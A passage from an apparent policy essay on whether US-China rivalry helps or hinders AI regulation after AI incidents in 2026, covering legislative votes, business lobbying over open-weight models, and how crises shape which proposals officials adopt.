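McGuire draws that conclusion. He expects a very damaging AI-driven attack or accident within a year and wants rules quickly. But he thinks that as long as China is close behind, adopting rules that would let it catch up will be extremely difficult politically, and perhaps unwise. He fears that a president might have to choose between stopping American AI systems from hacking companies and keeping the American lead. He proposes widening the lead first, by cutting China off from American chips, and using the time to regulate. On this view, the rivalry limits how the government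 can respond to the Hugging Face break-in, even though China had nothing to do with it.

The disagreement depends on how much a particular rule would slow American companies. McGuire estimates that China is six to eight months behind. The reviews in Trump's June order can last up to 30 days, which would use up about a sixth of a six-month lead if all work stopped, but companies keep developing new models during a review. Requiring companies to report break-ins within days would barely slow them. The race argument is strongest against measures like a legal limit on how fast capabilities can grow, which the SAFE AI Act would allow. July's events mostly supported incident reports and audits, against which the race argument is weakest. Some rules might protect the lead, since Chinese companies can distill only the models they can access.

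### Who has to be persuaded?

Crises change both what the public wants and which officials get their way. Before September 11, the people in Washington who wanted to remove Saddam Hussein were one faction among several. Afterwards their plan seemed to fit the situation, and the administration adopted it before any public campaign for war began. Although 15 of the 19 hijackers were Saudi citizens, no influential group had a plan to invade Saudi Arabia.

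On this account, the audience that matters most just after a shock is a small group of officials, legislators and their advisers, who tend to choose from existing proposals. Events in 2026 fit this reasonably well. The FRONTIER Act came from an earlier framework, Warner's testing proposal was older than the incident he cited, and the threat to Moonshot came from months of work on distillation. If the account is right, an AI accident could also strengthen a group whose favorite policy has little to do with the accident's cause, such as advocates of a ban on Chinese models.

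There is more evidence of how legislators respond to talk of a rival than of how the public does. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The House passed the ban in May, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The argument was not enough to save the ban, though senators may well have believed in the race and cared more about their states' power to protect children. In April 2026 the distillation bill, which was also justified by the Chinese threat, passed its committee unanimously.

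American businesses were harder to persuade than that committee. In July, when officials talked of acting against Chinese models, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Nearly 200 startups asked the government not to cut off their access to Chinese ones. Many of them had a commercial interest, since the Chinese models are often cheaper. The administration seems to have adjusted its claims to suit these businesses. Bessent and Kratsios both praised open-source AI and threatened action only over theft.

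There is little direct evidence of how this framing affects the general public. Myrick's experiment found that material about the Chinese threat brought Republicans' and Democrats' views of China somewhat closer, but it did not test whether they would accept new government powers at home. The survey experiments on cyberattacks varied who the attacker was. To test the framing, researchers would have to describe the same AI accident to all participants, mention China to only half of them, and compare how much regulation or spending each half supported.

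The legislative cases suggest that appeals to a foreign rival work best when the measure burdens foreigners or when lawmakers already half wanted it. The distillation bill would punish Chinese companies. The education act of 1958 gave money to American students, and its supporters had been trying to pass something like it for years. By contrast, the ban on state laws would have taken power away from the states that the senators represented. These are only three cases, and each had other causes, but the pattern would explain why China was a good enough reason to threaten Moonshot and never became a reason to regulate OpenAI.
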